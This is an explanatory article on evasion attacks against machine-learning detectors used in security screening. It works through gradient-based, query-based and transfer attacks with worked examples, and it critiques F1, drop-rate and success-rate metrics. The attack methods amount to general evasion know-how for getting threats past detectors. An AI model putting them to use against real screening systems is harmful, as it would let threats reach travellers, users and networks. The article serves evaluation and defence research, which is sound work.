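# Evasion attacks on AI used in security screening and detection: how far performance falls and which defences restore it

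## What is an evasion attack, and how is one made?

An evasion attack is a deliberate change to an input that causes a trained machine learning model to make a wrong decision. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Airports, banks, email providers and network operators use models to decide whether a bag, payment, message or connection is a threat. Attackers most want these models to miss a threat, so that it passes without an alarm or further inspection.

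In most of these systems, software first turns the object into a list of numbers, called its features, such as pixel brightnesses, word counts or packet sizes. The model then combines the features into a score and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) writes the score as $g(x)$, where $x$ is the list of features, and sets the threshold at zero, so an input with $g(x) \geq 0$ counts as malicious and one with $g(x) < 0$ as legitimate. To evade the model, an attacker starts from a malicious input with a positive score and looks for an altered version that does the same harm but scores below zero.

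The choice of threshold affects how hard the attacker must work. Most files on a computer are harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. Malware classifiers therefore often run with a conservative threshold, according to *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018). This means the attacker doesn't have to lower a malicious file's score as far to avoid detection. But an attacker whose file scores just below the threshold takes a risk, because the operator can undo the attack by lowering the threshold slightly. Biggio and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who lowers the score as far as the allowed changes permit.

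### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. In its newest version, a draft open for comment from November 9 to December 18, 2026, Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, and four co-authors sort attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage in the system's life, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The stage is what separates evasion from poisoning: an evasion attacker alters the inputs to a finished model, while a poisoning attacker tampers with the training data or with the model during training. (The draft has "SI" where a reader would expect "AI". An executive order now directs US agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in official documents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.)

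The draft builds on a March 2025 edition with the same title, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in which Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) class evasion as an integrity violation, meaning that the system keeps running but produces the predictions the attacker wants. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, object that the NIST scheme's categories overlap, so that model poisoning alone has three identifiers. Evasion has two, a general one and one for black-box evasion, which the Japanese guide combines into a single class. The single class is enough for measuring damage, provided that the tester states what the attacker knew.

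An attacker may want one particular wrong answer (a targeted attack) or any wrong answer (an untargeted attack). The two are the same for a detector that answers only "threat" or "no threat", because each input has only one wrong answer.

Attackers' knowledge of the model varies much more. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and training data. Few real attackers know this much. The main reason to study the case, given by Vassilev and colleagues, is to test a system against the worst adversary it could face. Their definition of white-box attacks includes adaptive attacks, in which the attacker also knows the defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. Gray-box attacks cover the range in between. The attacker might know, for example, which features the model uses but not the weights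 it puts on them.

The allowed changes need a limit, since an attacker who could change anything would replace the threat with something harmless. Researchers express the limit as a distance between the original input and the altered one, and the largest distance they allow is the perturbation budget, usually written $\epsilon$. The choice of distance reflects an assumption about the attacker. The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single feature, so a budget of 0.1 lets the attacker move every feature by up to 0.1. The $\ell_1$ distance adds up the sizes of all the changes, the $\ell_2$ distance is the straight-line distance, and $\ell_0$ counts how many features changed. For photographs, a small budget represents a change that a person would not notice. In security, the budget more often represents the attacker's effort or expense. In an example from Biggio and colleagues,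 a spammer can alter only a limited number of words before the message no longer works as an advertisement.

Some limits apply in only one direction. Adding content to a PDF file is easy, but removing it without corrupting the file is difficult, so a realistic test on PDF malware only allows feature values to increase.

### The optimisation problem

With these assumptions in place, evasion becomes a problem in constrained optimisation. Biggio and colleagues state it as

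$$x^* = \arg\min_{x} \; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \leq d_{\max}.$$

Here $x^0$ is the original malicious input, $d$ is the chosen distance, and $d_{\max}$ is the budget. The attacker looks for the input with the lowest score among all those within distance $d_{\max}$ of the original.

Attackers usually search by gradient descent. The gradient $\nabla g(x)$ lists how fast the score rises as each feature increases. The attacker takes a small step in the opposite direction, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and repeats until the score stops falling. If a step leads outside the budget, the attacker moves the point back to the edge of the permitted region (called projection) before continuing.

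Biggio and colleagues tried this on a detector of malicious PDF files, using 500 malicious and 500 harmless files and about 100 features, each the count of a structural keyword. They set the threshold so that 0.5% of harmless files caused an alarm, and they allowed the attacker only to add keywords. One target was a linear support vector machine, which scores each file by a weighted sum of its features. With five to ten additions, the altered files almost always evaded it. The gradient of a weighted sum is the same everywhere, so the search increased the most useful feature to its limit and then moved to the next.

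The neural network in the same test looked much sturdier, but for an unflattering reason. Far from the boundary its score was nearly flat, and a search that follows the slope cannot start where there is no slope. Biggio and colleagues then added a second term to the quantity that the attacker minimises:

$$F(x) = g(x) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i} k\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right).$$

The sum runs over $n$ known legitimate samples $x_i$. The function $k$ is large when $x$ lies close to one of them, $h$ sets what counts as close, and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. The term pulls the search towards regions with many legitimate files, even where $g$ gives no guidance, and adding it let the attacker evade the neural network far more often. Against the linear model, it made the attack less effective, because the search took a less direct path. A low success rate can therefore result from a search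 that got stuck, in which case a tester who stops there will overestimate how well the model resists attack.

### One step and many steps

Researchers who work on neural networks usually write the same problem from the other side. Training reduces a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when a model with parameters $\theta$ gives a poor answer for an input $x$ whose true label is $y$. The attacker tries to increase it:

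$$\max_{\delta \in S} \; L(\theta, x + \delta, y),$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the input and $S$ is the set of changes within the budget. For an input whose true label is "threat", raising the loss and lowering the alarm score are the same thing.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the quickest approximate solution, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

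$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every feature by the full budget $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. This single step is the best possible attack on a linear classifier under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, so a small linear example is enough to show how the method works.

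Take a detector with two features, each between 0 and 1, and the score

$$g(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2 - 0.5.$$

A threat arrives with features $(0.6, 0.4)$. Its score is $1.8 - 0.8 - 0.5 = 0.5$, and the alarm sounds. Let the attacker's budget be $\epsilon = 0.15$. The usual (logistic) loss for a true threat is $\log(1 + e^{-g(x)})$, and its gradient at this point is about $(-1.13, +0.76)$. The signs are $(-1, +1)$: to raise the loss, lower the first feature and raise the second. The step gives

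$$x' = (0.6 - 0.15,\; 0.4 + 0.15) = (0.45,\; 0.55),$$

and the new score is $1.35 - 1.10 - 0.5 = -0.25$. No alarm.

The score fell by 0.75, which is the budget times the sum of the absolute weights, $0.15 \times (3 + 2)$. Goodfellow and colleagues base their explanation of why adversarial examples exist on this product. If a model has $n$ features and the average size of a weight is $m$, an attacker who moves each feature by $\epsilon$ can shift the score by $\epsilon m n$, so the effect grows with the number of features even though the change to each one stays the same size. If the toy detector had 1,000 features with the same average weight size of 2.5, an attacker could push a score of 0.5 below zero by moving each feature by slightly more than 0.0002. Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect, because its pushes up and down mostly cancel.

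Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models, whereas earlier explanations had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. The success of such a crude attack supports their argument. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, an attack with a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9%. A neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The error rate of a model that separated 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A budget of 0.25 is not tiny, but people can still read the digits easily. For one photograph in the paper, a budget of 0.007 was enough to cause an error, which is about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record.

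Real networks bend, however, and the gradient at the starting point may be a poor guide to what happens a full $\epsilon$ away. Carlini and Wagner stress in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that the designers of FGSM built it for speed and never meant it to find the smallest possible change. The obvious improvement is to take many short steps. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, is

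$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than $\epsilon$, and $\Pi_{x+S}$ denotes projection. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, projection clips any feature that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value back to the limit. The steps below are for the toy detector, with $\alpha = 0.05$ and the same budget of 0.15.

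| Step | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.25 |
| 4 (after clipping) | 0.45 | 0.55 | −0.25 |

On a linear model, PGD ends at the same point as FGSM because the gradient never changes direction. On a neural network, the two can end at different points because PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, which requires one more pass through the model each time.

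The search could still settle on a weak attack when a stronger one exists, so testers restart it from random points inside the budget. Mądry and colleagues did so 100,000 times for each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that PGD is about as strong as any attack that relies on gradients alone. Their evidence comes from two collections of small images, and they acknowledge that it does not rule out rare points with much higher loss that gradients fail to find. Their formula can also be used for adversarial training, in which a developer runs the attack inside the training loop and teaches the model the correct label for each altered input.

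### The smallest change that works

FGSM and PGD take the budget as given and do as much damage as they can within it. An attacker can also turn the question round and look for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + \delta) \neq y,$$

where $f$ is the model's final decision and $\|\delta\|_p$ is the size of the change under one of the distances above. The toy detector has an easy answer. Its score of 0.5 divided by the total weight of 5 gives 0.1, so any $\ell_\infty$ change slightly above 0.1 gets through. Neural networks need a proper search, and the attack of Carlini and Wagner is the best-known example.

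The two kinds of attack produce different measurements. A fixed-budget test yields an attack success rate, the share of inputs that the model gets wrong when no change exceeds $\epsilon$. A minimum-change test yields a typical distance to failure. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) warns that an attack may do well at one value of $\epsilon$ and badly at another, so a single success rate can mislead. It recommends plotting accuracy over the whole range of budgets instead. The paper also compared 102 attacks and found that implementations of the same attack can differ widely. It scored each implementation on how close it came to the best known result, and one attack scored 90.9% from one software library and 26% from another. Testing with the weaker implementation would make a model seem far more robust than it is.

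### Attacks without access to the model

The methods described so far all need the model's gradient, which an outsider does not have. An outsider can instead query the model many times or build a substitute model.

If the model returns its score, the attacker can measure the slope by querying it. In the toy example, submitting $(0.60, 0.40)$ returns 0.50 and submitting $(0.61, 0.40)$ returns 0.53. The score rose by 0.03 for a change of 0.01, so the weight on the first feature is 3. One more query gives the second weight, and the attacker can then proceed as before. Vassilev and colleagues call such attacks score-based. Measuring every feature separately would take an impractical number of queries for an image with 150,000 values, so much of the research is on estimating the gradient from fewer queries.

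Many deployed products give only a verdict, alarm or no alarm, without a score. Decision-based attacks start from an input that the model already accepts and move it step by step closer to the real threat, keeping only the moves that the model still accepts. The search follows the boundary between the two verdicts. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. A thousand queries are practical against an online service, where a program can send them in minutes, but not against an airport scanner, where a traveller would have to put a bag through each time.

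A transfer attack needs few queries to the target, sometimes none. The attacker trains a substitute model, runs a white-box attack on it, and uses the adversarial examples on the target. Biggio and colleagues tested this on their PDF detectors. They gave the attacker 100 sample files, a fifth the size of the original training set, and the target's classifications of them. The attacker evaded detection only slightly less often than with full knowledge of the model.

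An attack built on a substitute model can work on the target even though the two have different weights and may have quite different designs. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to the linearity described earlier. They argue that models that learn the same task from similar data end up with similar weights, so a direction that lowers the score in one tends to lower it in the other. Vassilev and colleagues cite later studies that support this explanation. In several, the decision boundaries of different models ran close together or crossed, and in others a single fixed change fooled networks of several designs when added to most images. They also report that the target's existing fragility and the substitute's complexity affect how well an attack carries over.

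Attacks lose strength when they transfer from one model to another. Goodfellow and colleagues built adversarial images of digits on one network and tested them on a second, which misclassified 40.9% of them, compared with 89.4% when it was attacked directly. Keeping a detector's details secret therefore gives some protection, but on these figures far too little to rely on.

### When no real object matches the numbers

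In the toy example the attacker set the features directly, to 0.45 and 0.55. Real attackers have no such control. They can alter a file, a message or a stream of traffic, and the detector's own software computes the features from it. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, gave the standard account of this gap. They call the set of real objects the problem space and the set of feature lists the feature space. A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns an object $z$ into its features, $x = \varphi(z)$. A feature-space attack changes $x$. A problem-space attack applies some transformation $T$ to the object itself, and it succeeds if

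$$g\big(\varphi(T(z))\big) < 0.$$

But $\varphi$ generally has no inverse. Suppose an intrusion detector describes a network connection by its number of packets, total bytes and mean packet size, and one connection has the values 10, 6,000 and 600. A feature-space attack might lower the third number to 500 and leave the other two alone. No connection can have those three values, because 6,000 bytes in 10 packets make 600 bytes per packet. The detector would still score the altered list, and a researcher would record a successful attack that nobody could carry out. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies of network and phishing detectors in which attack methods developed for images gave infeasible results when features depended on one another.

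Evasion attacks are easier to make on images, which is partly why so much research uses them. Each pixel is both part of the image and a feature the model takes as input, so an attacker can use the model's gradients to work out how to change it. But an attacker trying to fool a camera or scanner controls a physical object rather than the pixels, and the effect has to survive changes of angle, distance and lighting.

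Software is at the other extreme. An attacker who wants to change one feature of a program often has to add other material to keep the program valid, and these additions unintentionally change further features, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. Because these changes may help the attack or undermine it, the attacker cannot simply follow the gradient and has to try real modifications, checking the score after each one.

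Pierazzi and colleagues set out four constraints that anyone designing such an attack has to specify. The attacker can use only the transformations available, which in many formats means adding content but never removing it. The altered object must keep its semantics, which for malware means it still does its damage. It must also look plausible to a human analyst. Finally, the alteration must survive preprocessing, such as image compression or the removal of unused code, which might strip it out before the model scores the object.

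Of these, preserved semantics has caused the most trouble. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers rely on tests, and a weak test can count a broken program as a success. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) re-examined ten earlier attacks on Android malware detectors. Many of the altered apps failed to build or no longer worked as intended, and most studies had checked little more than whether the app would install and start. Malicious code often runs in the background, so an app can open normally even when its harmful part is broken. The paper concludes that earlier work substantially overstated its success rates.

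Scano and colleagues, who were introducing a rival method and so had a reason to find fault, also criticise the attack that Pierazzi and colleagues built to demonstrate their own framework and presented as a realistic threat. Still, the standard Scano and colleagues apply, which compares how the app behaves when run before and after the change, is close to the one Pierazzi and colleagues proposed in their definition of preserved semantics. Scano and colleagues report that altered apps that pass this stricter test still evade detection at high rates.

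A feature-space result can therefore overstate the damage, because it may include changes that no real object allows. It can also understate the damage, because the small budget $\epsilon$ excludes larger changes. That limit makes sense for a photograph that must look unchanged, but Pierazzi and colleagues found that it matters less for software, where a file can change a great deal and remain just as harmful.

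### From spam filters to deep networks

Vassilev and colleagues trace the idea of evasion to theoretical work by Kearns and Li in 1988. The first practical target was the spam filter. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen edits to an email could get it past a linear filter. Lowd and Meek followed with "good word" attacks, in which the spammer queries the filter and pads the message with words typical of legitimate mail. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of research by Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), includes early work on physical security by Matsumoto and colleagues, who deceived fingerprint readers with fake fingers. By 2007 machine learning and computer security researchers were holding joint workshops on the subject.

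Researchers turned to gradient-based attacks in 2013. Biggio and colleagues published their attack on support vector machines and small neural networks that year. Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial example", showed in the same year that changes too small to see could make deep image classifiers fail. Vassilev and colleagues describe the two discoveries as independent, while *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) describes the work of Biggio and colleagues as anticipating that of Szegedy and colleagues. FGSM followed in 2014, Carlini and Wagner's attack in 2016, and PGD in 2017.

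The field grew as deep learning spread. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning published between 2021 and July 2024. Tekeste and colleagues complain that this growth led many people to believe the subject began in 2014, with images. It also left the evidence uneven. In 2019, Pierazzi and colleagues surveyed six years of publications and found over 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning. Only about 40 dealt with malware, and many of those changed only feature values.

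## What does a fall in the F1 score mean?

Researchers usually measure an evasion attack by scoring the detector on unaltered inputs and again on altered ones, then reporting the difference. The score is often F1, which combines missed threats and false alarms in one number. A stronger attack produces a larger fall, but the fall also depends on the number of threats in the test set, the alarm threshold, and the version of F1 used.

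### Four counts

A threat that raises an alarm is a true positive (TP), and one that passes is a false negative (FN), or miss. A harmless item that raises an alarm is a false positive (FP), and one that passes is a true negative (TN). Researchers call a table of these counts a confusion matrix.

Suppose a detector checks 10,000 items, including 1,000 threats. It raises an alarm for 95% of the threats and 1% of the harmless items. An attacker then disguises every threat, and the detector raises an alarm for only 40% of them.

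| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Threats before the attack | 950 (TP) | 50 (FN) |
| Threats after the attack | 400 (TP) | 600 (FN) |
| Harmless items, before and after | 90 (FP) | 8,910 (TN) |

The usual scores are ratios of these counts:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP + TN}{TP + TN + FP + FN}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}.$$

Precision is the share of alarms that are real threats, and recall is the share of threats that raise an alarm. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

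$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays near the lower of the two. A detector with a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.02 has an F1 of 0.04, although the ordinary average of the two numbers is 0.51.

The attack lowers F1 from 0.931 (1,900/2,040) to 0.537 (800/1,490). Precision also falls, from 0.913 to 0.816, even though the attacker changed no harmless items, because the same 90 false alarms now make up a larger share of all alarms. Accuracy drops only from 98.6% to 93.1%, because it mostly reflects the 8,910 correct clearances, even though the number of threats that get through rises from 50 to 600.

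Accuracy can also hide a drop in performance on real data, even with no attacker. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) tested Drebin, an Android malware detector, on malware from two sources. The change of source cut recall from 0.964 to 0.846, but accuracy only from 0.994 to 0.980.

### Several scores called F1

Many detectors sort items into more than two classes, such as different kinds of network attack. Each class then has its own F1, and macro-F1 is the plain average over all $C$ classes:

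$$\text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{i=1}^{C} F_{1,i}.$$

Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, warns that some papers use the same name for a different formula, the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. The two scores can differ by as much as 0.5. Weighted F1 counts each class in proportion to its share of the items. Micro-F1 pools the counts of all classes and equals accuracy when every item has exactly one label.

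The choice matters even for a detector with two classes. If "harmless" counts as a class, its F1 is 0.992 before the attack and 0.963 after it, and any average that includes it will make the fall look smaller.

| Score | Before | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.950 | 0.400 | 58% |
| F1 for threats | 0.931 | 0.537 | 42% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.962 | 0.750 | 22% |
| Weighted F1 | 0.986 | 0.920 | 7% |
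| Accuracy (micro-F1) | 0.986 | 0.931 | 6% |

Every row describes the same 550 additional misses. If a paper reports "F1" without saying which version it used, readers can't tell a mild attack from a severe one.

With many classes, macro-F1 can instead become too sensitive, because a class with a handful of examples counts as much as one with thousands. The network detector in Basuki and Kurniasih (2026), *Boundary-Seeking GAN-Augmented TabTransformer for Adversarially Robust Intrusion Detection*, reached 99.26% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 82.96%. Its F1 on web attacks was only 0.29. The rarest of the eight classes had seven examples in a test set of more than half a million connections. After the researchers added synthetic training data, F1 for that class fell from 0.857 to 0.750. The published precision and recall imply that two extra false alarms caused the whole drop, which lowered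 macro-F1 by 1.3 points.

### Drop rates, success rates and recovery

To compare detectors that start from different scores, researchers often divide the fall by the clean score. Basuki and Kurniasih call the result the performance drop rate:

$$\text{drop rate} = \frac{F_{1,\text{clean}} - F_{1,\text{attacked}}}{F_{1,\text{clean}}}.$$

The drop rate in the example is 42%. This measure is unreliable when the clean score is low. Basuki and Kurniasih report drop rates from 100%, where F1 fell to zero, to −337.5%, where the model did far better on the adversarial examples than on real traffic. Because F1 cannot exceed 1, that model's clean score for the class was at most 0.23. The model had also been trained on output from the same generator that produced the adversarial examples. Basuki and Kurniasih advise caution about such values and recommend a test with an independent generator.

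Attack success rates are even harder to compare, because papers define them differently. Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, counts only inputs that the model classified correctly to begin with:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{inputs classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it}}{\text{inputs classified correctly before the attack}}.$$

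If the 50 threats that the detector missed at first stay missed, this gives 550/950, or 58%. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) follows the same rule, then subtracts the success rate of random noise of the same size. The difference measures the damage caused by the attacker's choice of direction rather than by the model's sensitivity to any disturbance.

*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) uses the plain share of malware samples that the model classifies as harmless, which is 600/1,000, or 60%, in the example. The two rules nearly agree here because the detector missed few threats before the attack. If it had missed half of all threats before the attack, an attack that changed nothing would score 0% under Li's rule and 50% under the plain share.

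*RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, gives "success rate" yet another meaning, the relative fall in AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real image, so guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. An attack that reduced a perfect detector to guessing would therefore have a success rate of 50%. One of the attacks in *RAID* reached 64.8%, which means that the detectors, on average, ranked fakes below real images more often than above them.

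For defences, the useful quantity is the recovery fraction, the part of the lost score that the defence wins back:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{F_{1,\text{defended}} - F_{1,\text{attacked}}}{F_{1,\text{clean}} - F_{1,\text{attacked}}}.$$

Suppose a defence raises recall on disguised threats from 40% to 80% but doubles the false-alarm rate to 2%. F1 under attack rises to 0.808, and the recovery fraction is 69%. The fraction does not include any drop in performance that the defence causes when nobody attacks, so a tester must also report the defended detector's clean score.

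### Accuracy and F1 side by side

In *Testing the limits*, Zarras et al. (2025) built EVAISION, a tool that reports accuracy and F1 together. They tested five image classifiers against four attacks: FGSM, PGD, Carlini and Wagner's attack, and DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that moves an image across the decision boundary. The images came from three standard collections, one each of handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects, with ten classes per collection. They ran every attack five times and averaged the results.

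The falls in accuracy and F1 were within three percentage points of each other in all 60 combinations of model, attack and collection. For example, FGSM reduced a simple convolutional network's accuracy on the digits by 84 points and its F1 by 83. In the screening example above, by contrast, accuracy fell by 5.5 points and F1 by 39.

The contrast comes from differences in the test sets. The image collections have classes of roughly equal size, and the attacks altered images from every class. In a screening test, most items are harmless and the attacker leaves them alone, so they keep accuracy high however many threats the detector misses. The close match between accuracy and F1 in EVAISION therefore doesn't justify using accuracy in place of F1 in security.

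The same tables show that the size of a fall can look very different depending on whether it is measured in points or as a share of the starting score. Zarras et al. report points lost. On the everyday objects, DeepFool took 43 points of F1 from the simple network and only 12 from a network called MobileNetV2. But the simple network started with 59 points to lose and MobileNetV2 with only 13, so their drop rates are 73% and 92%.

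Some of the figures cannot be right. For the LeNet network, the study lists a clean accuracy of 91% and an error rate of 6% on the digits, and then an accuracy loss of 93 points. The comparison between accuracy and F1 is probably still valid despite such errors, since it holds in every table. The ranking of models is less reliable, both because of these errors and because the researchers did not tune the attack settings to each model.

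### The base rate

Let $r$ be recall, $f$ the false-alarm rate and $\pi$ the base rate, the share of all items that are threats. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2r\pi}{(1 + r)\pi + f(1 - \pi)},$$

which is a rearrangement of a formula in *Prevalence Threshold and bounds in the Accuracy of Binary Classification Systems* (2021). When threats become rarer, F1 falls even if $r$ and $f$ stay the same, as *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) also derives. The detector and the attack are identical in every row below.

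| Threats per 10,000 items | F1 before | F1 after | Drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.969 | 0.567 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 0.931 | 0.537 | 42% |
| 100 | 0.646 | 0.335 | 48% |
| 10 | 0.159 | 0.070 | 56% |

When 10 of 10,000 items are threats, the detector's F1 is poor even before an attack, because it raises about 100 false alarms for every 9 or 10 correct ones. The attack increases the share of threats that get through from 5% to 60%, whether there are 10 threats or 1,000, but it lowers F1 by only 0.09 with 10 threats, compared with 0.39 with 1,000.

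Real base rates are often nearer the bottom of the table than the top. Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that because attacks are rare, an intrusion detector needs an extremely low false-alarm rate to be useful. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) finds that researchers still underestimate how low that rate must be. Most machine learning detectors in the review raised alarms on about 1 in 100 harmless events, and rare exceptions got this down to 1 in 1,000.

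The base rate can also change how effective a defence appears. The defence described earlier, with 80% recall and 2% false alarms, recovered 69% of the lost F1 when there were 1,000 threats. With 10 threats, it recovers only 4%, because it catches four more threats but raises 100 more false alarms. An operator might well find that trade worthwhile even though it barely improves F1.

The F1 score also depends on how many of the threats the attacker disguises. If only 100 of the 1,000 threats are disguised, 60 of those 100 still get through, the same proportion as before, but the detector looks robust because F1 is still 0.902. To measure how well the detector resists the attack, testers should score the disguised threats separately.

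On a balanced test set, a detector can get a fairly high F1 without distinguishing threats from harmless items. If half of all items are threats, a machine that flags everything has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.667. That is higher than the 0.567 scored by the attacked detector in the top row of the table, even though almost 98% of that detector's alarms are real. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that, for a model with no information, flagging everything gives the highest expected F1, whatever the base rate.

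*What the F-measure doesn't measure* (Powers, 2015) describes developers who used this trick in language software that had to decide whether "water" was a noun or a verb. It is a noun about 90% of the time, so they raised their F-score by having the software always answer "noun". That gives a recall of 1, a precision of 0.9 and an F1 of 0.947.

### The threshold and the cost of mistakes

Lowering the alarm threshold catches more threats but raises more false alarms, so one detector has many possible F1 scores. *Don't Trust Us* (2026) ran an Android malware detector with its original settings and got an F1 of 0.770, with a precision of 0.931 and a recall of 0.657. Retuning the settings and the threshold, with no attack or defence involved, raised the F1 to 0.844, with a precision of 0.846 and a recall of 0.842. A study that retunes the threshold only for the defended detector could credit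 a gain of this size to the defence.

Lipton and colleagues showed that if a detector's scores are accurate probabilities, the threshold that gives the best F1 is half of that best F1. When the best F1 is 0.93, the alarm should sound at a probability of about 0.47, and when the best F1 is 0.16, it should sound at 0.08. This threshold does not depend on how much harm a missed threat would cause.

Even so, someone who follows the rule and raises the alarm once the probability reaches $t$ is acting as if one miss were as bad as $(1 - t)/t$ false alarms. Tuning for F1 therefore treats a miss as roughly equal to one false alarm in the first case and to between 11 and 12 in the second. An airport may be willing to search thousands of harmless bags to avoid one miss, while an email provider may prefer letting some spam through to losing a genuine message. A weighted version of the score, $F_\beta$,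 lets the tester favour recall or precision, but researchers commonly give them equal weight.

F1 also leaves out true negatives. Ninety false alarms lower F1 by the same amount whether they come from 9,000 harmless items or from 90,000, although the false-alarm rate is ten times lower in the second case. *AsmRAG* (2026) tested a malware detector that compares program code with known samples. Across three threshold settings, F1 moved only from 0.941 to 0.954, while the false-alarm rate on harmless functions fell from 2.3% to 1.1%, against the designers' limit of 1%. Someone choosing by F1 alone would have had little reason to prefer any one setting.

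### Scores that cover every threshold

Some scores avoid the choice of threshold by covering all of them. AUROC is one. For models that locate objects in images, such as those that mark suspicious items in an X-ray image of a bag, the usual one is mean average precision (mAP). The model proposes boxes, each with a label and a score, and a box counts as correct if it overlaps the true object closely enough. The tester ranks the boxes for one class by score and notes the precision each time a correct box appears. Average precision is the mean of those values, with a zero for each object that the model never finds:

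$$AP = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \text{precision at the } k\text{th correct box}, \qquad mAP = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{i=1}^{C} AP_i,$$

where $N$ is the number of real objects in the class. (Benchmarks differ in how they smooth the values.) Suppose there are two objects, and the correct boxes rank first and third. The precisions are 1 and 2/3, so AP is 0.83. If an attack pushes the second object down to fifth place, its precision becomes 2/5 and AP falls to 0.70. Powers describes mAP as a kind of area under the curve of precision against recall. It shares F1's dependence on the base rate, because precision does.

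However, an operator runs a detector at one threshold, and an average over all thresholds can hide how well it performs at that one. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* compared a neural network that finds vulnerable code with a much simpler model. Their AUROC scores were almost equal, at 0.984 and 0.986. At a false-alarm rate of 2.9%, the neural network found 81.8% of the vulnerabilities, while the simpler model found 96.3%.

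### Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate

A tester can instead start by deciding how many false alarms are tolerable. The tester sets the threshold so that, say, 1% of harmless items raise an alarm, then measures recall with and without the attack. For the example detector, recall falls from 95% to 40% at every base rate in the table. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) used this method at a 1% false-alarm rate, altering only the malicious samples and gradually increasing the size of the changes.

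The right false-alarm rate depends on the workload. At one false alarm in 100, a checkpoint screening 10,000 bags would have 100 extra searches, which it might manage, but a network with a million connections would have 10,000 alerts. *SEED* (2026) therefore compares malware detectors at rates as low as 1 in 10,000. Measuring such low rates takes a lot of data. At that rate, a test set with 9,000 harmless items would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so the threshold would depend on one or two unusual items.

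Recall at a fixed rate also does not measure precision, so an operator still needs the base rate to work out how many alarms will be real.

### Curves over the perturbation budget

All the comparisons so far use one attack strength. The alternative is the curve over a range of budgets $\epsilon$ that Cinà and colleagues recommend. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define it for accuracy as

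$$\rho(\epsilon) = \frac{\text{number of inputs with } d(x) > \epsilon}{\text{number of inputs}},$$

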